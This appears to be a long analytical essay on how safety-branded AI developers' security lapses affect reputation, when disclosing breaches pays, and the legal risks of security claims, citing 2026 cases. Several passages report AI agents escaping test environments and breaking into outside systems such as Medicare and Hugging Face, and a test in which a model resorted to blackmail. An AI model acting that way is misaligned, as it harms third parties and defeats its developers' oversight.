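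Researchers have found a similar pattern in press coverage. *CEO hypocrisy*, a working paper on large listed American companies from 1992 to 2007, looked at chief executives who were paid more than factors such as their skills and the demands of the job would justify. They were more likely to get negative coverage for it if their companies gave generously to charity, and less likely if their companies had good records on matters such as diversity and the environment. A related study of 1,477 companies and more than 12,000 news articles, described in INSEAD Knowledge's *When Doing Good Garners Bad Press*, also found that consistency between philanthropy and pay affected coverage.

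Much depends on whether the reputation and the lapse count as being in the same field. Charity and executive pay are not obviously one subject, but the working paper groups them because both show how much an executive cares about others. It also argues that an executive who gives away company money sacrifices little of his own, but would sacrifice a lot by turning down excessive pay. If he does the first and not the second, people doubt that he was ever generous.

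The same reasoning could apply to AI companies. Warning the public about dangerous models is relatively easy for a developer, whereas strict everyday security costs money and slows down its researchers. A lapse in everyday security could therefore make the warnings seem insincere. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos for months is evidence that its warnings are sincere, because the delay was expensive.

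Majid and Rhee (2018), in *Firm/product reputation and new-product recalls*, found that a product's reputation can have the opposite effect to the reputation of the firm that makes it. So customers' opinion of Claude as a tool might protect Anthropic when their opinion of the company does not, or the other way round.

### What happens after data breaches

There is less research on security itself, and it mostly concerns stolen customer data. *Too Good to Be True* (2020), by D'Arcy and three colleagues, found a higher risk of data breaches among companies whose good works were peripheral to the business, such as charitable gifts or recycling programmes, especially if their social record was otherwise poor. Companies that had built social responsibility into their core activities had a lower risk. The paper suggests that some hackers are not just after money and pick targets whose virtue they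 think is fake.

If they are right, a hypocritical image can attract attacks as well as worsen the reaction to them. But companies that take social responsibility seriously may also manage their computers better, which would explain part of the pattern even if hackers don't care about hypocrisy. The state agencies and criminal groups most likely to want model weights would presumably want them regardless of the developer's image.

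Makridis (2021), in *Do data breaches damage reputation?*, tracked reputation measures for 45 companies between 2002 and 2018 and found a decline only after the largest and most prominent breaches. Ordinary breaches apparently did not hurt a company's standing, perhaps because people had come to see them as a normal downside of using large companies. This suggests that buffering and the hypocrisy penalty both have little effect unless a lapse is serious enough to hold public attention. The sample was small, and every company in it was large enough for someone to track its reputation, so the result is weak evidence about a young company with a narrow range of products.

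Neither study directly tests whether a reputation for good *security* makes a breach more damaging, which would be the closest equivalent of Janney and Gove's result. For now, the prediction that it does is based on their findings about governance.

### How the gap arises without deceit

A company's security may fall short of its image for reasons other than dishonesty. In a 1977 article, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described decoupling, the separation of what an organisation says in public from what it does inside. They argued that organisations adopt many policies and job titles because outsiders expect them and because they make an organisation look legitimate. These policies often fit badly with the daily work, so the organisation keeps both but lets them diverge, and avoids inspecting its own work too closely.

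Schools were one of their examples. A school carefully records which teachers are certified and which grades pupils have completed, but seldom checks what happens in the classroom. Everyone involved may sincerely believe in education. They assume in good faith that qualified people are doing their jobs, and this assumption lets the school keep running.

An AI company can drift in the same way. One team writes the safety framework and consults outside experts on it. Another team, under pressure to ship a product, packages the software, and a third hires contractors to run tests. The first team may be entirely sincere, and the others may never have read the parts of the framework that apply to them. Fast growth makes this worse, because the company hires people faster than it can train them and adds systems faster than it can review them. A strong safety culture may help hide the gap between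 the framework and practice, since people who trust their colleagues' motives have less reason to check their work.

A company can seem hypocritical even if it doesn't know that its practices fall short of its stated policies. Wagner, Korschun and Troebs, in *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy*, found that people may see a company as hypocritical because of deceptive practices or mere inconsistency. Jordan's research on "honest hypocrites" shows that people can forgive inconsistency in those who admit it, but a company can't admit a gap it doesn't know about.

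A strong reputation may at least make a company quicker to fix a lapse. Rhee (2009), in *Does Reputation Contribute to Reducing Organizational Errors?*, returned to American car recalls and found that carmakers with middling reputations did worst at reducing defects. The others had more reason to improve, either to repair a poor reputation or to protect a strong one. But recalls are public, so carmakers and their customers could both see the errors. A theft of model weights may go undetected, which would leave the company with less to learn from.

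### Is security part of "safety"?

Under these findings, the reaction to a lapse at a safety-branded AI company depends on how people define safety. If they think of safety as the model's behaviour, a leaked document is unrelated to what the company is known for, and Janney and Gove's result implies that general goodwill will reduce the damage. If they think of safety as keeping dangerous technology under control, a security failure undermines what the company is known for, and the brand should make the damage worse.

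Lapses differ in how closely they relate to safety. A leaked blog post or product code has the weakest link, although critics did draw the connection when Anthropic leaked its code. Stolen weights have a close link because a thief can run the model without safeguards, and a containment failure has the closest because the model itself does the harm. The hypocrisy penalty should therefore be smallest for accidental exposure and largest for containment failures. The lapses of 2026 don't fully fit this pattern, as Anthropic's image featured most clearly in coverage of the code leak. That may be because a careless mistake is easy to understand, or because three other companies had containment failures that summer, which removed the contrast between Anthropic and its rivals.

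Audiences will also differ on whether a security lapse counts as a safety failure. A security specialist will probably count stolen weights as one. A business that uses Claude to summarise contracts may care only whether its own data leaked. National security officials may treat any weakness as a safety matter. The same lapse could therefore earn a company sympathy from one group and a penalty from another.

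Companies have some influence over whether security counts as part of safety, but Anthropic and OpenAI gave up most of it when they included the security of model weights in their safety frameworks. If weights were stolen, either company would find it hard to argue that security is a separate matter. They could argue this more credibly about accidental leaks of other material, which those commitments never covered.

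#### Carmakers are not AI developers

None of these studies covers an AI developer, and differences between the industries could change the results. American carmakers had many recalls over 25 years, and buyers who lost confidence in one make could choose another at their next purchase. There are few leading AI developers, and a business that has built its software around one model may find it expensive to leave. It might stay after a lapse but use a competitor for new projects. But customers who can send the same request to several models can switch within minutes.

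Researchers can also use a listed company's daily share price. OpenAI has no such price, and Anthropic had none until after its 2026 lapses became public, so an event study could not cover OpenAI's lapses or those 2026 lapses at Anthropic. Google and Meta are listed, but their share prices also reflect their advertising businesses.

Another difference is that most of the research concerns social responsibility, which is usually peripheral to a company's business, while safety is close to the centre of what Anthropic sells and why people join it. That makes the governance result in Janney and Gove a better guide than the charity result in Godfrey and his colleagues, and so makes a hypocrisy penalty more likely. The charity result may still hold for people who see Anthropic's safety work as a service to the public.

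Severity is the hardest difference to allow for. The worst outcomes in these studies were scandals, recalls and lawsuits that companies mostly survived. Nobody has data on how the public would react if a stolen AI model helped someone kill large numbers of people. After a disaster on that scale, the developer's good reputation would probably protect it very little.

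## Should a company disclose more, promise less or spend more?

A company whose security falls short of its image can be more open about its failures and defences, make more modest claims, or spend more on protection. The case for openness is strongest when a lapse has harmed somebody else, because the victim may need to act and often has no other way of finding out. Whether to claim less or spend more is harder to decide, and depends largely on how many lapses outsiders discover. If many stay hidden, a company may earn the most by making strong claims and buying ordinary security.

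### Two delays at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed the company's technology, and stole details from their conversations. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* (2024). OpenAI told its employees and board in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*. The New York Times broke the story in July 2024.

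OpenAI said the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. It also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known link to a foreign government, so it saw no threat to national security. Since customers had lost nothing, OpenAI had little reason to alarm them. But it reached its view of the hacker without telling the FBI, which has far more experience of tracing intruders, and any company would like to conclude that a breach was minor. The breach worried Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager, enough that he sent the board a memo about the company's security, according to Fortune (2024).

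In the 2026 case, an OpenAI model got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, the Australian government's national health insurance system, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August, while reviewing its records after the attack on Hugging Face. It notified the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The prime minister made the breach public two weeks later. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and said that the company's response "was not good enough".

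Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. He also said that staff saw the breach as a technical matter, so they contacted their technical counterparts rather than ministers, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Waiting for the facts lowers the risk of making a false statement, but it delays the victim, who can start checking its own systems as soon as it knows that something has happened. Kwon agreed that the Australian agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, so the agency could do nothing about it while OpenAI waited. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

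OpenAI handled the Medicare breach better than the 2023 one, in that it told an outside party without being caught first, yet it suffered more. Its silence in 2023 led to some critical articles a year later, while its late email about the Medicare breach led to a rebuke from a prime minister and a public apology. The cases also differ in that OpenAI was the victim in 2023, whereas in 2026 its own model was the intruder and people were already worried about its agents. But an executive who looked only at the harm to the company could wrongly conclude that silence is safer.

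#### OpenAI's new rules

In early September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki that spring, and that company officials knew about it and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI had also admitted some incidents only after outsiders reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages.

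On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing cases in which its models do things nobody intended. It conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Any employee can now flag a case for investigation. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* reports that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a little more work within twelve. OpenAI set no time limit for complex cases, including those where it may have to notify somebody outside the company, so a breach like the one at Medicare would probably have had no deadline for publication.

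Kwon's promise in October partly fills that gap. He said OpenAI would notify affected parties even before it fully understood an incident, and that it had told New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. But the public may still have to wait, and OpenAI decides what counts as an incident, which was the problem with the wiki. Kwon said the company would support mandatory disclosure, and the European Union already has reporting deadlines for serious incidents.

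### Does it pay to confess first?

Psychologists use the term "stealing thunder" for revealing one's own failure before anybody else can. In the courtroom research behind the idea, mock jurors were less likely to convict a defendant whose own side had brought up the damaging evidence. A confession goes against the speaker's interest, so listeners tend to think it honest. They may also assume that a fault is less serious if the speaker did not try to hide it.

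In *Softening the Blow*, Fennis and Stroebe (2013) tested this on companies in three experiments with Dutch students. In one, 65 students read that a fictitious company's drug could cause headaches. Some read that the company had announced this itself, and others that an outside agency had discovered it. The students could then order a free health check from the same company. Of those who read that the company had announced the problem, 59% ordered the check, compared with 13% of the others.

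The other two experiments also varied the company's reputation. In one, 71 students read about a chemical spill into the Rhine and rated the company's trustworthiness on a five-point scale.

| Who revealed the spill | Company with a poor reputation | Company with a good reputation |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 2.83 | 2.77 |
| An environmental group | 2.31 | 2.78 |

Confessing helped only the company with a poor reputation. The last experiment, about an insurer that had wrongly rejected its customers' claims, had a similar result. Fennis and Stroebe suggest that a confession adds little for a well-regarded company because people already expect it to be honest, and that its reputation protects it from suspicion of a cover-up.

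If this applied to AI companies, a developer with a safety brand would gain little by being the first to disclose its own lapse. But students in the comparison group heard the news from an outsider and were not told that the company had hidden anything. A company shown to have known about a lapse and kept quiet would probably fare worse. The good reputation in the spill experiment also came from business success, such as satisfied shareholders and an innovation prize, rather than from the company's environmental record. A reputation in the same field as the failure can do more harm than good.

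*Should the shady steal thunder?* (2018), an experiment with 273 Dutch participants, found that companies with a good reputation kept more trust and more willing buyers after confessing than companies with a bad one did. This may only mean that they started with more trust. Confessing also worked better than leaving the news to others when a product had caused harm. That is somewhat encouraging for companies that lose control of a model, but the public might see the loss of control as a moral failure, especially if the company knew its test environment was weak.

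#### Honest but not competent

The experiments closest to the case of a safety-branded company concern a fictional politician who campaigned against corruption and then took money from a prohibited donor. In *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024) asked 201 Canadian students to judge him. Some learned of the donation from an official committee and others from the politician. In some versions he also explained why he was confessing or how his team had found the problem. When the researchers pooled this experiment with five similar ones, some about a doctor guilty of malpractice, they found that such explanations made the wrongdoer seem more trustworthy and credible, even when he added no facts about the wrong.

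This supports Kwon's conclusion that a company can speak before it knows everything. It can start by saying how it noticed the problem and why it is disclosing it. Anthropic did something similar in July 2026, when it explained that it had found its three break-ins by reviewing its test records. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can also hurt if it reveals that the wrongdoer spoke only because somebody was about to expose him. Google disclosed its model's break-ins after a newspaper asked, so it would have gained less from giving its reasons.

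The explanations did not make people see the wrongdoer as more expert. This limits how much confessing can help a company after a security lapse, because customers want to know whether it can keep intruders out as well as whether it is honest.

The company also should not praise its own candour. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that confessing worked when people were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. An announcement that opens with three paragraphs about the company's commitment to transparency before mentioning the breach makes that purpose obvious.

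#### What investors do

Evidence from share prices seems at first to strongly support disclosure. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the accounting researchers Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared cyberattacks that American companies disclosed between 2010 and 2015 with attacks that companies hid and others discovered.

| | Fall in three days | Fall in a month |
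|---|---|---|
| Company disclosed the attack | 0.3% | 0.72% |
| Outsiders discovered it | 1.5% | 3.56% |

For a company worth $10 billion, the difference over a month is $284 million. But most of this may not be due to the concealment. Companies tended to hide their worst attacks, which the researchers confirmed using the companies' own damage estimates and an index based on the kind and number of records stolen. Those attacks would have hurt the share price more however the news came out. The study is better evidence that companies hide serious attacks than that hiding them lowers the share price.

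Amir and his colleagues think fear of lawsuits is probably the main reason companies stay silent about attacks, since lawsuits follow disclosure almost automatically. *How to tell the crisis* describes the resulting tension between communications staff, who want quick and full disclosure, and lawyers, who worry about every word. Yet companies in industries with a high risk of litigation disclosed more attacks. Amir and his colleagues explain that concealing an attack is also expensive when somebody is likely to sue over the concealment.

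Disclosing a breach quickly may also help. Nanyang Technological University (2026) reports research in which rapid public disclosure significantly strengthened investors' confidence. But companies that can disclose quickly may simply be better organised, which could explain some of the effect.

A company can also reduce the attention a breach gets by choosing when to disclose it. In *Firms time announcements of data breaches to bury the bad news* (2022), Jens Foerderer and Sebastian Schuetz found that companies time these announcements to coincide with other big news, and estimated that this reduces the median loss of market value from $347 million to $85 million. A short disclosure deadline would make this harder, because the company would have less time to wait for a busy news day.

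#### Does criticism teach silence?

In May 2025 Anthropic published test results in which its model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, and unflattering headlines followed. Fortune (2025) suggested that other companies might respond by revealing less about their own models. This concern is reasonable, because a rival that sees Anthropic get bad press for a test it chose to run and publish can avoid similar coverage by not running the test.

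If confessing earned a company complete forgiveness, it could neglect its security and apologise each time. Journalists and customers can therefore criticise the lapses a company reports, so long as they criticise the ones it hides much more harshly. They can also ask companies that have reported nothing how hard they have looked for lapses.

### Which details help an attacker?

Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some details of their security secret. Cryptographers try to design ciphers that stay secure even when the enemy knows everything except the key, but a company is much messier. It has thousands of accounts and machines, some of them misconfigured, and an attacker who doesn't know which ones are must spend time looking and risk detection.

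Secrecy is also convenient for a company with poor security, because it can refuse to answer questions in the same words as a company with good security. Wang and colleagues think companies could safely publish more than they do, but accept that security concerns may justify some silence. One way to tell whether keeping a detail secret is justified or merely convenient is to ask whether publishing it would save an attacker work.

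| Detail | Value to customers | Value to an attacker | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The class of attacker that the defences should stop | High | Low | Everyone |
| Who tested the defences, for how long, and whether they got in | High | Low after repairs | Everyone, after repairs |
| The cause and length of a past lapse | High | Low after repairs | Victims at once, everyone else soon after |
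| Roughly how many people can reach the weights | Moderate | Some | Everyone, as a broad range |
| Exceptions to controls, and the limits that trigger an alarm | Moderate | High | Outside assessors |
| Flaws that the company has not yet repaired | Moderate | Very high | Those who must repair them or protect themselves |
| Names of people with access to the weights | Low | High | Staff who need to know |

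A company can publish the result of a security test without publishing how the testers got in, because customers mostly want to know how well the defences work, while attackers mostly want to know where they are weak. Some details, such as the exceptions that Anthropic redacted from its August risk report, matter to both customers and attackers. An outside assessor could read those details and publish only a verdict.

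A company can benefit from publishing a general description of its security programme even when nothing has gone wrong at the company itself. Insurance Journal (2019) describes an experiment in which people rated a company as an investment before and after a competitor suffered a breach. The company's ratings fell on average, but they fell least when it had described its programme for managing cybersecurity risk both before and after the breach. This is relevant to AI companies because Anthropic expects a serious incident at any leading developer to hurt the others. However, the participants could not check whether the programme was any good.

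### The case for promising less

A company that claims only what it can deliver has less to fear from a lapse. The experiments on hypocrisy suggest why, since people did not harshly judge "honest" hypocrites who had admitted the relevant fault beforehand. A modest claim is also more useful to customers than a promise of "industry-leading security". If a developer says it can stop criminals but not the best state hackers, a bank can decide which data to keep off the developer's systems.

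Promising less can protect a company from charges of dishonesty, but not from bad publicity. In August 2026, Anthropic conceded that it could not stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. When the Financial Times reported in December that the company was vulnerable to state hackers, nobody could fairly accuse it of having claimed otherwise. The story still made headlines, and Gupta led with the companies' vulnerability to China and other governments, mentioning the earlier admission only near the end.

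The main objection to promising less is that high promises put pressure on rivals. Michael Gerstenhaber, a product manager at Anthropic, told Fortune that by sharing its safety standards the company was "putting pressure on all the labs" in a "race to the top". If the company with the best reputation promises less, its competitors can do the same and still look respectable. A head of security who wants money or a delayed launch can also cite the company's public promises.

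There is some evidence of a race to the top, though none of it is conclusive. OpenAI published its first safety framework three months after Anthropic did, but political pressure on both companies that year could also explain the timing. Companies may also follow each other in relaxing their safety policies. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy used much the same reasoning about competitors as OpenAI's 2025 escape clause.

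The objection assumes that the company will keep its high promise, or at least come close. A promise that it quietly abandons may do more harm than a low one, because rivals learn that they can do the same. A high promise is worth making if it changes what the company does, for example by winning the security team a bigger budget, even if the company falls a little short. If nobody at the company acts on it, customers and rivals are both better off with a smaller promise that is true.

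A company can be honest and still keep much of the pressure on rivals if it separates what its defences can do now from what it intends them to do by a set date. For example, it could say, "We can probably stop criminal groups today, and by next December we will have paid outsiders to test whether we can stop a state." This approach works best for new promises. A company that lowers an existing promise will appear to be retreating, even if the new wording is more accurate, and critics attacked Anthropic for this in 2026.

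### What better security costs

Of the three choices, only spending more makes theft harder. Brianna Rosen thinks that protection against a highly capable state requires measures such as isolating networks and giving fewer people access. These measures could slow research, so much of the burden is lost time.

A researcher on an isolated network cannot download a software library directly or paste an error message into an outside tool. Somebody has to check the library and carry it across. If only a few people can access the weights, everyone else has to wait for one of them whenever an experiment needs a change. Each wait may be short, but a research team has many of them throughout the day.

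Suppose, as an invented example, that these measures slow research by 10%. Work that would have taken a year then takes

365 / 0.9 ≈ 406 days,

a delay of about six weeks. In most industries that would hardly matter. But Amodei has said that the leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could use up a large part of a company's lead. The delay would recur every year, although people would presumably get used to the new methods and lose less time.

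A company can't buy everything it needs to defend itself. According to Gupta, Rosen also argued that the companies would need more help from the US government, including classified threat assessments and specialised security expertise. A company that does not know how a foreign intelligence agency is trying to get in may spend a great deal on the wrong defences.

Poor containment is expensive too. Information Age reports that, in the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its old records for misbehaviour by its agents. Its models were working through about 50 petabytes of data on some 7,000 dedicated processors. At that rate the search would cost over $180 million in a year, and it cannot undo the incidents it finds. The figure gives a rough idea of what OpenAI could have saved by monitoring its tests properly at the time. Kwon said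 it now monitors them in real time.

Some security improvements are quick and inexpensive. Anthropic could probably have prevented its code leak by having a second person or an automated check inspect each release. It would make little sense to isolate a research network against foreign spies while leaving such gaps open. Once a company has made these simple fixes, it faces the harder decision of whether to slow its research to protect against attackers it may never see.

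### A worked example

A simple formula shows how these choices interact. All the figures that follow are invented, and the unit could be millions of dollars a year. Let

payoff = B − C − p(L + H),

where B is what the brand earns, C is spending on security, p is the chance of a lapse that becomes known, L is the ordinary cost of such a lapse, and H is the hypocrisy penalty. A company that makes a strong claim and buys ordinary security gets

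100 − 20 − 0.30 × (50 + 150) = 20.

The table compares this with two alternatives. In the first column of results, every lapse becomes known. In the last column, only half do, and the company loses nothing from hidden lapses, so p is half as large.

| Strategy | B | C | p | L | H | All lapses known | Half known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong claim, ordinary security | 100 | 20 | 0.30 | 50 | 150 | 20 | 50 |
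| Strong claim, strong security | 100 | 50 | 0.10 | 50 | 150 | 30 | 40 |
| Modest claim, ordinary security | 40 | 20 | 0.30 | 50 | 0 | 5 | 12.5 |

The company does best to back its strong claim with strong security if every lapse becomes known, but to make the claim without paying for that security if half stay hidden. This change doesn't require the company to become less honest. Strong security costs an extra 30 and benefits the company by preventing lapses that would have embarrassed it, so the security is worth less when fewer lapses become known. With these figures, it is worth the cost only if more than three-quarters of lapses become known.

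The modest claim does poorly in both columns because the company gives up 60 in brand earnings to avoid a penalty it may never incur. A modest claim beats an unsupported strong one only if the hypocrisy penalty is above 200 when every lapse is known, or above 400 when half are hidden. Promising less therefore serves a company's self-interest only if broken promises are penalized very heavily, and there was little sign of that after the lapses of 2026. Companies also have an ethical reason not to mislead customers, which the formula leaves out.

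A company could also combine a modest claim with strong security, but it would then lose 15 a year even if every lapse became known (40 − 50 − 0.10 × 50). In this example the brand's earnings pay for the security, which lends some support to the case for ambitious promises, provided that the company actually spends the money on security.

#### Why a company keeps quiet

Suppose the company discovers a lapse nobody else knows about, and confessing would reduce the hypocrisy penalty from 150 to 50. If it confesses, it loses 50 + 50 = 100. If it stays silent, it loses 200 if the truth comes out and nothing if it doesn't, so it can expect to lose less by staying silent unless the chance of discovery is above 50%. Amir and his colleagues found a similar pattern in practice. They estimated that managers disclose an attack once there is a 40% chance that investors already believe it has happened.

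By this reasoning, OpenAI had little to gain from reporting the Medicare breach if the Australians would not have found it, so it deserves some credit for reporting it. But it sent the email only days after Reuters exposed the wiki episode, when the chance that somebody would uncover other incidents must have looked higher than usual.

#### What an outside check changes

Outside checking can make strong security profitable again, even if half of all lapses remain hidden. Suppose customers will pay for a claim of strong security only after an independent assessor has confirmed it. A company with ordinary security can then earn no more than 40 from its brand, and its best payoff is 12.5. A company with strong security gets 40 minus the cost of the assessment, so it does better if the assessment costs less than 27.5. The assessor only has to be able to tell strong security from ordinary security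 and be willing to report the difference, and can do this without discovering every theft.

The formula makes secrecy look better than it is, because a hidden lapse can still do the company great harm. For example, a rival may use stolen research to catch up without anyone knowing why. The formula also omits harm to third parties, which is the main reason to worry about the security of AI companies. If attackers use a stolen model to help them attack a hospital, the hospital suffers whether or not the developer ever learns of the theft.

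Each lapse, hidden or not, does an average harm of D to other people. When half of lapses are known, a strong claim is worth 50 − 0.30D to society as a whole with ordinary security and 40 − 0.10D with strong security. Strong security is better for society when D is above 50, but the company still earns more with ordinary security. For the theft of a highly capable model, D could be many times the company's own loss.

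Some of this cost is already reaching outsiders. Kwon suggested to the Australian inquiry that the country's organisations invest more in protecting their websites against AI agents. That is sensible advice, since other people may deliberately use such agents to attack them. But website owners would also be paying for protection against companies like OpenAI, even though they earn nothing from OpenAI's brand.

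## When does a false or broken security promise break the law?

A company can break the law by misdescribing the security it has today, even if nobody breaks in. It runs much less legal risk when it fails to deliver security it hoped to have later, and almost none when it praises itself in vague terms. The legal position is changing for AI developers because California and the European Union now require them to publish or maintain certain protections.

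### Praise, promises and statements of fact

In September 2026 Anthropic claimed to have "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". American courts would probably treat this as puffery, meaning praise too vague for a sensible listener to rely on. Anthropic named no safeguard or rival in the claim, so nobody could prove it false. Two months earlier, it had stated on a web page that its models "are protected by two-party controls". A court could check whether that was true by looking at the access records.

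What a security claim means also depends on its audience. "Secure" means very little in an advertisement, but it may mean a lot in reply to a bank that has asked whether a supplier encrypts its files.

A promise about the future is harder to challenge legally. If a company says it will finish a security project by July and doesn't, the statement was not necessarily false when the company made it. A critic would have to show that the company never meant to do the work or knew that it couldn't. Anthropic calls the dated goals in its roadmap "not hard commitments", which makes this even harder to show. A missed promise can also breach a contract, but normally only a party to the contract can sue, and a public policy or a pledge to the White House isn't usually a contract. When Anthropic openly dropped its promise to pause development, it probably gave few of the people who had relied on that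 promise a legal claim.

### Consumer law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under a 1983 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive. Private citizens cannot sue under Section 5, but states have similar laws, which their attorneys general enforce.

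Zoom told users for years that it protected meetings with "end-to-end" encryption, which should mean that only the participants can access the contents. In 2020 the FTC alleged that Zoom held keys that could have let it access them too. The FTC did not need to show that Zoom had listened to any calls. Zoom settled without paying a fine, agreeing to run a security programme and have an outsider assess it every other year. Two of the five commissioners dissented, objecting among other things that the settlement did nothing for users.

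A company often pays little for a first offence under Section 5, but the resulting order makes the next offence expensive, as happened to Twitter. Intruders twice took administrative control of the service in 2009. The FTC alleged that Twitter had given almost all its employees that control while telling users that it had measures to protect their information from unauthorised access. The settlement order barred Twitter from misleading users about security for 20 years. In 2022 Twitter paid $150 million for breaking the order, because it had collected phone numbers and email addresses for account security and then used them to target advertising.

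Twitter's original wording was fairly general, but the FTC still treated it as a claim about real protections. Vague wording therefore may not protect an AI company whose security practices are poor enough.

It is harder to say whether AI developers' claims about the security of model weights are material to consumers. A chatbot subscriber may care whether strangers can read their conversations but never think about who could copy the model. But the FTC presumes that express claims are material, and a business customer might well choose a supplier because of such a claim. Anthropic's unqualified claim about two-party controls on its web page could therefore matter legally. If one of the redacted caveats in its August risk report allowed some employees to access the weights alone, the claim could mislead customers, who would have no way to see the exception. There is no public evidence that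 any of the caveats does this.

#### The FTC's inquiry into AI developers

On 30 September 2026, a senior FTC official confirmed a broad investigation into AI safety that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The official said the agency was looking into allegations of unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. Two weeks later, the FTC subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

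The contents of the subpoenas are less certain. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) relies on one unnamed person, who said that each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and requests documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The same person said the FTC planned to make top executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations later. If the request does cover marketing, investigators will be able to compare what the companies told customers with what their own staff were writing at the time, which outsiders have never been able to do.

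A subpoena of this kind is not an accusation. A case over the summer's break-ins would differ from those against Zoom and Twitter, which concerned the companies' own users, whereas the AI models broke into organisations, many of which had no dealings with the developer. The FTC could instead argue that the developers' testing was unfair, which would not require it to find a false statement. It would have to show substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits.

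#### California's suit against OpenAI

States have moved faster than the FTC. On 14 October at least eight of them sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, mostly over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to children and vulnerable adults. They also claimed that OpenAI had misled people into thinking ChatGPT was adequately tested for safety, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*.

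California's case is much more about security. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation after the attack on Hugging Face, followed it with a subpoena, and sued on 16 November. When he announced the subpoena, he said that AI companies have "a moral and legal responsibility" to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks, including during testing, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

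*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, rests on two older laws, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisance. Under the unfair competition law, a business practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped from their test environment. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. That makes a claim of constant oversight hard to defend, so this part of the case may depend on exactly what OpenAI had told the public and when.

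The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise, so OpenAI could defeat the deception claim and still lose the case. Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct put the public at risk, and he wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI developer has found, and pointed to the reports and safeguards it has published since July.

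Bonta also says nobody knows the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not answered his office's detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes this as an accusation of stonewalling. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

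### Securities law

Securities law protects people who trade a company's shares. To prove ordinary fraud, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or an investor must show that the company made a false or misleading statement, that a reasonable investor would think the statement important, and that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Investors must also show that the statement caused them a loss.

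#### SolarWinds

The SEC's best-known case over security claims was against SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes software for managing computer networks. In 2020 it emerged that hackers working for Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in its updates, which thousands of customers installed. The SEC sued the company and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, in 2023.

Much of the SEC's case against SolarWinds was about a "Security Statement" on the company's website. In it, SolarWinds told customers that it limited employees' access to what their jobs required and enforced strong passwords. The SEC alleged that many employees had broad administrative rights and that the company often failed to enforce its password rules. The SEC relied heavily on internal messages in which staff complained about security.

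In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case against SolarWinds but allowed the fraud claim over its Security Statement to continue. The company had written the statement for customers, but investors could read it too, and its passages about access and passwords were specific enough to be false. He dismissed the claims over press releases, blog posts and podcasts because the company's praise in them for its own commitment to security was puffery. He also found that the company's warnings to investors about cyberattacks were adequate.

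The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, saying that its decision did not necessarily reflect its view of other cases. No court decided whether the Security Statement was false, and one trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges. But SolarWinds had by then settled a separate shareholder suit for $26 million, so security claims can cost a company money even when the regulator drops its case.

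AI companies publish documents that resemble the Security Statement. Anthropic's list of ten controls is one, because it describes specific measures the company says it has in place. But Anthropic also admits in the same report that it could not stop the most capable states. This admission lowers its legal risk, because an investor could hardly claim to have expected protection from them.

#### Alphabet

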